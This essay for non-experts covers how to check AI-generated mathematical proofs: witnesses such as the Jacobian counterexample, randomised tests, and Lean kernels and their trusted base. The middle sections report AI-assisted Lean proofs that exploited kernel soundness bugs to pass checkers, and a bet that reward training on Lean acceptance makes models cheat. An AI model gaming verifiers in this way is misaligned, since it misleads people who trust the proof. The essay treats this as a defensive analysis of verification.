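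Some of a checker's objections will be mistaken. *QEDBENCH* found that in complex analysis, AI judges were often harsher than experts, who accept certain routine steps without a written reason. A non-expert shouldn't discard a proof over one vague complaint about missing detail. It is better to ask the checker exactly which line fails and why, and to request a numerical example if possible. If the checker withdraws the objection as soon as the user questions it, the user learns something about the checker but still doesn't know whether the line is sound.

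## Results that come with a check anyone can run

An objection to a proof is most useful when it gives the reader something to calculate. Some results have the same advantage, and a non-expert can confirm them without asking for anyone's opinion. Suppose a chatbot claims that 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime and gives two factors:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

2^67 − 1 and 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 both equal 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Anyone can check this by multiplication, however the factors were found, whether by months of calculation, a lucky guess or a model that usually gets such questions wrong. Many calculators round numbers this long, so the check needs pencil and paper or a program that keeps every digit.

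The multiplication proves that 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime, but it doesn't prove that the two factors are prime. If the chatbot also claims that they are, that claim needs its own test.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A non-expert can check a far more famous result in almost the same way. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind November's Riemann Hypothesis announcement, posted on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), he credited Claude Fable 5.

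The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn each point (x, y, z) into a new point (u, v, w) using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At each point, such a map has a number called its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space there. If the determinant isn't zero, the map keeps nearby points apart. In the form that Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it in 1939, the conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first and return every point to where it started. The points may have any number of coordinates. Alpöge's map has three, and Terence Tao gives it on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026):

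- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

This map refutes the conjecture because its determinant is a nonzero constant and it sends two different points to the same point. No second map can undo that, since it would have to send one point back to two places. Two merging points are enough, although Smithsonian magazine describes a counterexample as making "all the points merge".

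The second fact takes only fractions. At (0, 0, −1/4), both x and y are zero, so u = −1/4, v = 0 and w = 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. This gives:

- u = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- v = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0). A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), goes there too.

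The determinant takes more work. It combines nine rates of change, which describe how fast u, v and w each change as x, y or z changes. At the point (1, 1, 0), the rates are 13, 41 and 8 for u, 30, 52 and 12 for v, and −4, −3 and −1 for w. The standard rule for a determinant gives:

13 × (−52 + 36) − 41 × (−30 + 48) + 8 × (−90 + 208) = −208 − 738 + 944 = −2

Checking the determinant at one point proves little, because it has to be −2 everywhere. Algebra software can check all the points at once by working with the letters x, y and z instead of numbers. The determinant is a polynomial, and Tao points out that its degree could have been as high as 18. For a polynomial of that degree to reduce to a constant, 1,329 coefficients would have to be zero. Multiplying everything out with the software shows that they all are.

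The Quantum Calculus blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a few lines of Mathematica code that do both checks. The code below does the same in SymPy, a free algebra library for the programming language Python.

```
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, Rational, expand
x, y, z = symbols('x y z')
u = (1+x*y)**3*z + y**2*(1+x*y)*(4+3*x*y)
v = y + 3*x*(1+x*y)**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(4+3*x*y)
w = 2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z
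F = Matrix([u, v, w])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
print(list(F.subs({x: 0, y: 0, z: Rational(-1,4)})))
print(list(F.subs({x: 1, y: Rational(-3,2), z: Rational(13,2)})))
```

The program should print −2, followed by the values −1/4, 0, 0 twice. The reader has to run it personally, because a chatbot's report that it ran the code and got −2 is another claim the reader would have to trust. Changing the 4 in the first formula to a 5 and running the program again shows that the program can detect a wrong formula, because the determinant is then no longer constant (at (1, 1, 0) it becomes −108).

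The reader still has to trust the software's algebra, which another program can repeat, and the statement of the conjecture, which was in textbooks long before Claude existed. The reader doesn't have to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the announcement. Mathematicians had already verified the result when Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026) was written, even though the details of how Alpöge had prompted the model were still private.

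The software check also works when an AI model's opinion is wrong. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that none had been found and that the conjecture remained open, presumably because its training data ended before July. A non-expert who relied on that reply would have rejected a correct result that a laptop can confirm in seconds.

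The map refutes the conjecture in three dimensions. Extending it with extra coordinates that it leaves unchanged refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension too, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed all this with the proof assistant Isabelle within a day or so of the post, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They make no claim about two dimensions.

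### Programs that return a witness

Computer scientists have designed ordinary programs whose answers users can check in this way. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns a witness with each answer. The witness is an easily checked proof that this particular answer is correct. A separate checking program takes the question, the answer and the witness, and accepts the answer only if the witness proves it correct.

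Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. If a program answers that this is possible, its witness is a seating plan. If the program answers that it is impossible, its witness is a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests in the ring would have to alternate between tables, and because their number is odd, the first guest would have to sit at both. The host can check either witness against the list of quarrels. Such a ring exists whenever no seating plan does, but the host doesn't need to know that to check the answer.

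Another example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 391 and 299, a program might return 23, with the equation 23 = 4 × 299 − 3 × 391 as the witness. The user checks the equation and that 23 divides both numbers (391 = 17 × 23 and 299 = 13 × 23). Any number that divides both 391 and 299 must also divide the right-hand side of the witness equation, which equals 23, so no common divisor can be larger than 23.

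Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher adopted this approach after a bug in their software library, LEDA. In 1991, the library gained a program that decided whether a network could be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Two years later, a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The published method was correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly. Later versions return either a layout without crossings or a part of the network that makes one impossible.

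McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checking program isn't enough, because the user must also be able to understand why the witness proves the answer. The Jacobian counterexample shows that a witness can be easy to check but harder to understand. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) notes that the third formula factors as w = x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which is enough to show that no polynomial map can undo Alpöge's. Undoing the map would turn w back into a single variable, which can't be the product of two non-constant polynomials. The factorisation is quicker to check than the two points that the map sends to the same place, but it takes more algebra to see why it rules out an inverse.

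The user still has to trust the checking program. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues argue in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that this is manageable because the checking program is usually much simpler than the program that found the answer. Current tools can prove a checking program correct even when they could not prove the original program correct.

### Freivalds' test

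McConnell and colleagues trace the idea back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial check for multiplication. Casting out nines, an old check of that type, replaces each number with its remainder after division by 9, which is easy to find by adding up the digits. Both factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 leave remainder 1, so their product should too, and it does. But swapping two digits of the product doesn't change the sum of its digits, so the check always misses that mistake, and a dishonest prover could exploit this.

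The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check for matrix products that chooses its test at random, so no particular error always escapes it. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product AB has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). Suppose a prover claims the product is C, with rows (4, 10) and (10, 21), so the last entry is wrong. The user, who doesn't know AB, checks the claim as follows.

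1. Toss a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones. Suppose it is (1, 1).
2. Multiply B by r. Each row of B gives one number, 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 6.
3. Multiply A by the result, (2, 6). This gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 14 and 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 30.
4. Multiply C by r. This gives 4 + 10 = 14 and 10 + 21 = 31.
5. Compare (14, 30) with (14, 31). They differ, so C is wrong.

If the coins had given (1, 0), both calculations would have produced (4, 10) and the check would have missed the error. The list (0, 0) also misses it, while the other two possible lists, (1, 1) and (0, 1), reveal it.

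A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes a single round with probability at most 1/2, as lecture notes on *randomized algorithms* from the University of Washington show. If an entry in column j of C is wrong, the coin for that column decides whether the entry's error counts. However the other coins land, at most one outcome of this coin can make the errors in that row cancel, so at least one outcome exposes the mistake.

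If each round uses new coin flips, a wrong product passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million after 20 rounds. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes at most three million.

Multiplying probabilities is valid here, unlike for repeated approvals by AI checkers, because the user's own coin tosses make the rounds independent, whatever the prover did and however subtle its mistake. The user must toss the coins after the prover has committed to C. Otherwise, a prover with advance access to the result (1, 0) could hide any error in the second column.

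### Weak checkers and powerful provers

Lecture slides from Georgetown University present this kind of problem as a contest between an untrusted prover and a verifier with much less computing power. Complexity theorists have developed this arrangement into a general theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier tosses coins, asks questions and finally accepts or rejects a claim. A sound protocol has two properties:

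- Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it, either always or with high probability.
- Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it except with some small probability, whatever the prover does and however powerful it is.

Suppose someone who can't tell red from green is holding two balls, and a friend claims that the balls are different colours. The holder puts them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers give the holder excellent evidence of a difference they can't see.

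A probabilistically checkable proof replaces the conversation between prover and verifier with a text in a special format. The verifier reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the text is. A correct proof always passes, and if the claim is false, any text fails at least half the time. Repeating the test makes the chance of error as small as the verifier likes.

This works only because the format spreads every error across the text. Georgetown's slides use the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most n give the same value for at most n inputs. Suppose two lists of ten numbers differ in one place. A reader who checks one random place has a one in ten chance of noticing. But for each list, there is a polynomial of degree at most nine that takes the list's values, in order, at 1 through 10. If someone tabulates both polynomials at the same million points,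 the tables agree in at most nine places, so checking one random place almost certainly reveals a difference. The full construction needs further tests, because a dishonest prover could write a table that doesn't come from such a polynomial.

### Why this doesn't rescue a prose proof

In the early 1990s, computer scientists showed that any proof a program can check efficiently has a version in this format. But the conversion has to start from an exact procedure that accepts or rejects every possible proof, and ordinary mathematical prose has no such procedure. Even the mathematicians who read The Gap couldn't agree on whether to accept it. So a non-expert can't have a chatbot's 150 pages converted and then read a few symbols at random. Picking random sentences from the original text doesn't help either, because a proof can fail at a single step, which the sample could easily miss.

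A language model is a program, so an AI checker could serve as the procedure. The short proof would then show, with near certainty, that this model approved this text. It would add no evidence that the text is correct, because the model would still accept incorrect proofs at the same rate. Certifying the mathematics itself requires first turning the prose into a formal proof of an exact statement.

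Several groups have tried to attach short cryptographic proofs to Lean files. In a 2026 MIT student report, *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues ran an existing Lean checker inside software that produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. The cryptographic proof shows that the checker accepted a proof of a particular formal statement, without revealing that proof. An earlier Stanford project, zkPi, did something similar for a more limited part of Lean's language.

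This method took 957 seconds to produce a certificate for the theorem that n + m = m + n. The certificate was about 4 kilobytes and took 276 milliseconds to check, while Lean checks the original 61-kilobyte proof in 2.6 milliseconds, about 100 times faster. The certificate was about the same size for all three simple theorems tested, so the method could become attractive for enormous files such as the 17 million lines that Alpöge published. For now, its main benefit is secrecy, which a non-expert usually doesn't need from a proof.

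Cryptography also can't make up for a faulty checking program. Wang and colleagues describe how Google used a certificate of this type to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a form of encryption, without publishing the algorithm. The security company Trail of Bits then exploited bugs in Google's code to make a valid certificate for an even better algorithm, which it didn't have.

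### Claims with no known short test

Most theorems are general statements, which rarely have a short test. For example, if the Jacobian conjecture is false in two dimensions, a single map could show this, as Alpöge's did for three dimensions. But no collection of examples can prove the conjecture true. According to Monash Lens, computer-assisted work has confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100, which leaves infinitely many degrees unchecked.

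A claim about all cases can still have a short check if someone finds a way to replace the separate cases with one calculation. The determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 at every one of infinitely many points, and a finite calculation with the map's coefficients proves it. One ring of quarrelling guests is enough to rule out every seating plan. McConnell and colleagues call finding such certificates "an art form that is still developing", and many problems have no known certificate.

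Disproving a general statement does not always produce an object that is easy to check. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Refuting it would mean naming the last such pair, and the claim that no later pair exists is itself a general statement. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture also needed expert readers because it makes a claim about infinitely many values of n.

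When a proof has no short test, even a careful expert can wrongly accept it. In November 2004, the mathematician Mel Hochster announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture. Agol (2004) forwarded his message as *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*. Hochster knew of at least five published proofs that had turned out to be wrong, so he had spent about 100 hours checking every detail before he wrote, "It is correct." A January 2006 comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* reports that Dean was still trying to repair a flaw. The comment is weak evidence on its own, but *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (November 2026) still lists the two-dimensional case as open.

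## What a proof assistant checks and what must still be trusted

A program that checks every step can catch the kind of flaw that Mel Hochster apparently missed in Carolyn Dean's proof. But someone first has to write the proof out in full, which is tedious and makes the proof hard to read.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), the computer scientist Robert Pollack split the question of how such a proof can justify believing a theorem into two: is it really a proof, and what does it prove? A program can deal with the first question, though seeing Lean finish without an error isn't enough to settle it. The second concerns statement match, which *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee.

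### From source text to kernel

This complete Lean proof shows that if a equals b, then b equals a.

```
theorem turn_around (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  apply Eq.symm
  exact h
```

The first line names and states the theorem. `Nat` stands for the whole numbers, starting from 0, and `h` is a label for the assumption that a = b. The second line uses `Eq.symm`, a theorem from Lean's library that swaps the two sides of an equation, so only a = b remains to be shown. The third line supplies `h` as the proof of a = b.

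The kernel never sees these three lines. A much larger part of Lean, the elaborator, first translates them into one expression in Lean's core language:

```
fun a b h => Eq.symm h
```

This expression is the proof object. It takes two numbers and a proof that the first equals the second, and returns a proof that the second equals the first. The kernel checks it as follows.

1. `Eq.symm` turns a proof of x = y into a proof of y = x.
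2. h is a proof of a = b.
3. So `Eq.symm h` is a proof of b = a.
4. The theorem says b = a, so the kernel accepts.

Without the second line of the original, Lean would reject the proof, because h proves a = b and the theorem is b = a. No mathematician would object to the omission, but the kernel rejects a proof with a missing step, even an obvious one.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* (2026) compares the kernel to an auditor who doesn't need to know the business, only whether the accounts balance. The proof object can therefore come from an unreliable source. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) gives an example from HOL Light, an older proof assistant with a very small kernel. The theorem is that dividing m by n leaves remainder m exactly when n is 0 or m is less than n. (HOL Light defines the remainder of m divided by 0 as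 m.) The proof names four earlier theorems, and a general-purpose search tool works out how to combine them. Nobody has to trust the search tool, because every step it finds must pass the kernel's check.

### Proofs that another program can recheck

Since the proof object contains every step, Lean can export it for a different program to check. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proof objects that a small, separate program can check. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began a project to check mathematics by computer in the late 1960s. Slides from ITP School 2023, a summer school on proof assistants, contrast this with HOL Light, where all reasoning must use a few basic rules inside the program. Both approaches aim to make correctness depend on a small amount of code, which according to the slides makes a proof assistant dramatically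 more reliable.

A June presentation (Lean, 2026) listed four kernels: the official one, written in the programming language C++, nanoda and nanobruijn, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Anyone can write another kernel and submit it to a public website that hosts them.

A kernel's mistakes are also easier to fix than an AI checker's. If a kernel accepts something false, a programmer can find the faulty rule, correct it and rerun all the earlier proofs. When an AI checker approves a wrong proof, there is no faulty line to correct. Its developer can train a better model, but someone has to test the new model to find out how often it makes the same mistake.

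One disadvantage of the kernel is that a soundness bug can make it accept a proof of 0 = 1, a conclusion that a language model may well flag as absurd.

### What "it compiles" leaves open

People often say that a Lean proof compiles, meaning that Lean processed the file without reporting an error. This is weaker than it sounds.

In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a proof or any step in one. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025) introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 = 2, whose entire proof is `sorry`. The same proof would work for 2 = 3. Lean gives a warning and continues checking, because mathematicians use `sorry` as a placeholder while they work on other parts. In a file of many thousands of lines, the whole theorem can depend on one leftover placeholder, and the warning is easy to overlook.

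An author can also add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones:

- `propext` says that two statements count as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` says that when somebody groups objects by treating some of them as equivalent, the equivalent ones become equal in the new collection. This is how 1/2 and 2/4 can be the same fraction.
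- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick a member of any collection that has one, even without a rule for picking. In Lean, the principle that every statement is either true or false also comes from this axiom.

Most mathematicians use all three principles without thinking about them, but a non-standard axiom might simply be the theorem the author wanted to prove.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof uses, directly or through other theorems. The list is empty for the three-line proof above. A leftover placeholder appears in it as `sorryAx`. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, includes a formal disproof of the unit distance conjecture whose list contains only the three standard axioms. But the list doesn't cover assumptions the author wrote into the theorem's statement, so somebody has to read the statement to find them.

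Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why a fourth axiom in the list deserves attention. In September, the company's researchers displayed a few lines of Lean that seemed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, with blue check marks beside them. The code used `native_decide`, a feature that lets a theorem rest on the output of a compiled program instead of on steps that the kernel checks. For one extreme input, the compiled version of a text-handling function gave a different answer from Lean's own definition of it. This created a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The kernel worked correctly, since the code had added the program's answer as an axiom, which appeared in the list after the three standard ones. A Lean developer proposed a fix for part of the problem about 90 minutes after the report, and fixing the rest took five days.

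Lean files can also contain programs that run while Lean is checking them. Mathematicians use these to add notation and automate routine steps, but an attacker could write one that interferes with the check. The Lean project offers a tool called comparator to guard against this. Somebody first states the theorem in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Comparator then confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement from the standard axioms, and replays the proof through the kernel without relying on any code that came with it. A non-expert can run comparator but still needs somebody competent to write or check the separate file.

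### The Collatz proof of July 2025

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture in almost a century.

On 13 July 2025, a member of the Lean community's chat forum passed on a claim that somebody had proved the Collatz conjecture in Lean with no `sorry`. Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, was sceptical but admitted to lacking the experience to check it. Other members took about 12 minutes to check it.

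Five minutes after the post, Michael Rothgang remarked that 140 lines seemed impossibly short. A minute later, Aaron Liu noticed that the statement didn't exclude 0. Half of 0 is 0, so the procedure never gets from 0 to 1, and the theorem as written was false. The file's loading instructions also named a part of Mathlib that apparently never existed, and its first numerical step amounted to the claim that 2 is at most 3/2. When Rothgang fixed the loading instructions, Lean reported 32 errors, and he concluded that nobody had ever run the file through Lean.

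The file may have contained no `sorry`, as claimed, but that was no evidence that the proof was correct, because Lean had never accepted the file. Ruben Van de Velde saw some progress in this, because people used to post inscrutable documents that somebody had to read to find the nonsense, and now it was enough to point out that the code didn't compile. Eric Wieser added that people who write such files often insist that theirs do compile because Lean's build command ran without errors. In fact the command had skipped the proof, since it processes only the files included in the project's settings.

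Sweeney needed a working copy of Lean and some help with the loading instructions to find the 32 errors, but no mathematics. The missing exclusion of 0 was harder to spot. Testing 0 takes only arithmetic, but the reader first has to know that `Nat` includes it.

### The Collatz disproof of July 2026

A year later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the same conjecture, produced with AI assistance. This one contained no `sorry` and did compile. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a version of nanoda that was about a week old. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from an account of the affair by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator.

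Kumar's file appeared on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug. A kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any theorem. The developers posted a fix one hour after the report, Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. According to Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026, the bug could be exploited even through comparator.

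nanoda didn't have this bug. It made the check that the official kernel left out, but an unrelated check was missing elsewhere. Jeremy Chen had already reported that second fault, and nanoda's fix came about a week before the report on Lean. So anyone who had run an up-to-date nanoda on 25 July would presumably have seen the two programs disagree. lean4lean, on the other hand, shared the official kernel's bug, because its authors had adapted that part from the official code.

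Two separately written programs therefore approved the proof because of two separate mistakes. Such a coincidence is unlikely when faulty proofs arise by accident. If two kernels each accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But someone can search for a file that passes both kernels, and a strong AI system can search for a long time. The system needn't intend to deceive. A loop that keeps trying until the checkers accept will also keep a file that exploits their bugs, if it finds one.

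It isn't clear how much of this happened in July. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become good enough to find this kind of fault. Kumar had a stake in the demonstration, since his company uses Candle, a competing checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

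Other kernel bugs turned up in the same summer. The Lean project fixed one on 22 July 2026 that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to that day's release notes. Comparator was already enough to guard against it. But according to later notes, some bugs get past comparator unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

A release on 21 August closed three more routes to a proof of False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models. No single outside checker was enough in all three cases. According to Lean (2026), the outside kernel nanoda rejected the false proofs based on one bug. It was immune to another, a memory fault in the software that the official kernel runs on, which could be exploited only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. But it accepted the false proof based on the third bug, although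 the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it.

According to Lean's notes for September 2026, these three bugs needed a deliberately constructed input and matter for proofs from an untrusted source. This is less reassuring for a non-expert than for mathematicians who check their own work, because a file from an AI prover is a proof from an untrusted source.

### More kernels or a smaller one

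De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works. It took two distinct bugs to defeat two programs, and users can protect themselves by keeping both up to date. According to the June presentation, disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* (2026), de Moura answers mathematicians who ask whether Lean has bugs and whether they can trust it. He points to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long and which community members ran through checkers they had built themselves. In November, Xataka reported that every kernel had accepted the Riemann Hypothesis proof too.

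Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, argued instead in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel has to do too much. He acknowledged that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, which let a proof assistant accept a false theorem.

The Collatz bug was in the code for inductive types, which are definitions that build objects in stages. The whole numbers, for example, can be built by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding the next number. Lean's kernel handles these definitions itself. Isabelle and HOL Light construct them outside the kernel from simpler principles, so a mistake normally leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long.

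Lean's kernel can run a function and use the answer in a proof, while HOL Light has to justify each step of the calculation through its basic rules. That ability may make a larger kernel worthwhile for people writing their own proofs. For a non-expert with a file from an AI prover, Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel seems stronger, because every kernel feature is another place where the prover's search could find a flaw.

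The two remedies are compatible. Breitner has been developing lean-inductive-models, a step towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler terms that a simpler checker could handle. The tool caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had produced from one of the August bugs.

A more demanding second check is to prove the theorem again in a proof assistant with a different logic. All the Lean kernels are meant to implement the same rules, so a fault in the rules would affect them all. Bernstein proved all the theorems in one of his papers first in Lean and then in HOL Light. He estimates that the computer-checked proofs for his four papers took a few weeks each. AI systems may greatly reduce the work of proving a theorem twice, though a system that misunderstood the claim could write the same wrong statement in both proof assistants.

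### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether, within a year, somebody will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to come out. The proof counts only if at least two experienced Lean programmers have spent time on it. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

The specialist betting on this outcome argues that AI companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. The other specialist, who writes Lean tools professionally, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks a cheating file will look odd when inspected in some way. For example, if someone writes out the crucial definition in Kumar's file as ordinary Lean code, the elaborator reports an error before the kernel is involved. The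 first specialist says that anyone who reviewed that file, including Claude, could see that it was cheating.

That last detail suggests that AI checkers are better suited to looking for suspicious code in files Lean has already accepted than to approving proofs. A specialist can then confirm what they find. The main difficulty is file size. Even the more optimistic bettor worries about an exploit in a file of millions of lines, far too many for people to read.

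### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be a real one. It includes more than the kernel, but not the AI prover, the search tool that found the steps, or most of the elaborator.

| What must be right | How it failed, or could fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement and the definitions it uses | The 2025 Collatz file didn't exclude 0 | People who compare it with the original claim |
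| The axioms | Trail of Bits' proof had a fourth one | The axiom list |
| The kernel | A missing check let Kumar's disproof through | Other kernels, all up to date |
| The software under the kernel | Older versions of GMP, a library for large numbers, could give wrong results | Kernels that don't use the same software |
| The compiler, operating system and hardware | A fault could change the kernel's answer | Other people's computers |
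| The procedure | The build command skipped the proof | Strangers who repeat the whole check |
| The logic | The axioms could contradict each other | A century of use, and proofs in other systems |

A non-expert can do some of this alone, since running the axiom command, comparing its output with three names, and installing the latest nanoda take no mathematics. Most of the other rows depend on the work of many strangers, who can repeat one another's checks. A non-expert who has only an AI company's announcement that Lean accepted its proof must trust the company for the entire procedure, but if ten unconnected people download the file and get the same result, the non-expert hardly needs the company's word that Lean accepts it.

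### Checkers with proofs of their own

Because a kernel is a program, people can try to prove that it never accepts a false theorem. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, a 2006 paper by the system's creator, John Harrison, describes an early version of such a proof, done in HOL Light itself.

Harrison ran into a limit that Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931. A consistent system that can do basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, meaning that it can't prove that its rules never lead to a contradiction. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be worthless in any case. Harrison instead proved two neighbouring results:

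- HOL Light's logic is consistent, assuming an extra axiom about sets. Bernstein describes this as a large-cardinal assumption, which asserts that an extremely large infinite set exists.
- Without its axiom of infinity, which says that infinite collections exist, the logic is consistent. The full logic can prove this.

Harrison concedes that one could call these results pointless, since each assumes something stronger than it proves, but he argues that they cover most of the mistakes people actually make. Nearly all the bugs in HOL Light and related systems had come from renaming variables incorrectly. Such bugs would produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof about the weaker logic would expose them.

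He also admits that a bug in HOL Light could undermine the proof that HOL Light has no bugs. This resembles Roxanne checking her fuel gauge by reading it, but it is less circular. Her check would pass whatever was wrong with the gauge, while a bug in HOL Light would matter only if it let through a false step in this particular proof. Other people can also repeat the proof with different software.

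Harrison's proof left out the rules for making definitions and covered a close approximation of the real program, not the program itself. Eight years later, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues filled both gaps in *HOL with Definitions*. They used set theory to specify what each statement in the logic means, then proved that the rules of inference, including those for definitions, lead only from true statements to true statements. They also proved that a working kernel follows these rules. The kernel is written in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. Candle later extended the guarantee to the machine code that the processor runs.

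Lean doesn't yet have a kernel that has been proved correct. Mario Carneiro and others are building lean4lean partly to prove one correct, but inductive types, where the Collatz bug lay, are among the last parts left to do. A finished proof would have to state precisely which definitions the kernel should allow, so the proof would fail if the kernel were missing a check on those definitions.

Even Candle's guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and that the processor behaves as specified. Trust in the processor rests on experience with machines, so Tymoczko's point about the four-colour proof applies here too. The hardware is the smaller worry, because a random fault that makes one computer accept a false proof is very unlikely to recur on another. Switching computers can't test whether set theory is consistent, but an inconsistency would cast the same doubt on theorems in ordinary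 textbooks as on the AI-generated one.

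## Whether the formal statement says what is claimed

Even a kernel with a flawless correctness proof would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Someone who wants to know whether a claim is true therefore also needs the formal statement in the Lean file to agree with the claim in ordinary words (statement match).

No kernel can check whether the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary words, because that claim isn't part of its input. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example in which an AI system is asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" instead of "odd". The resulting statement about primes is true, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. Including the original sentence as a comment in the file wouldn't help, because Lean ignores comments.

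Most readers would notice if "odd" in the original became "prime" in the formal statement. Other mismatches are much harder to see because the two statements look almost the same.

### Statements that look right

Lean's arithmetic differs from school arithmetic in a few places. Every division in Lean has to give some answer, and by convention dividing by zero gives zero. So Lean accepts this proof that some fraction x satisfies 1/x = 0, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics:

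```
import Mathlib

theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The symbols `∃ x : ℚ` mean "there is a fraction x such that", and the proof offers 0 as the example.

Whole numbers (`Nat`, or `ℕ`) have two more conventions. Subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0, and division drops the remainder, so 7 / 2 is 3. These conventions are deliberate and don't lead to contradictions, because Lean's theorems about subtraction and division include the conditions they need. But an author who forgets the conventions can easily state something they didn't mean.

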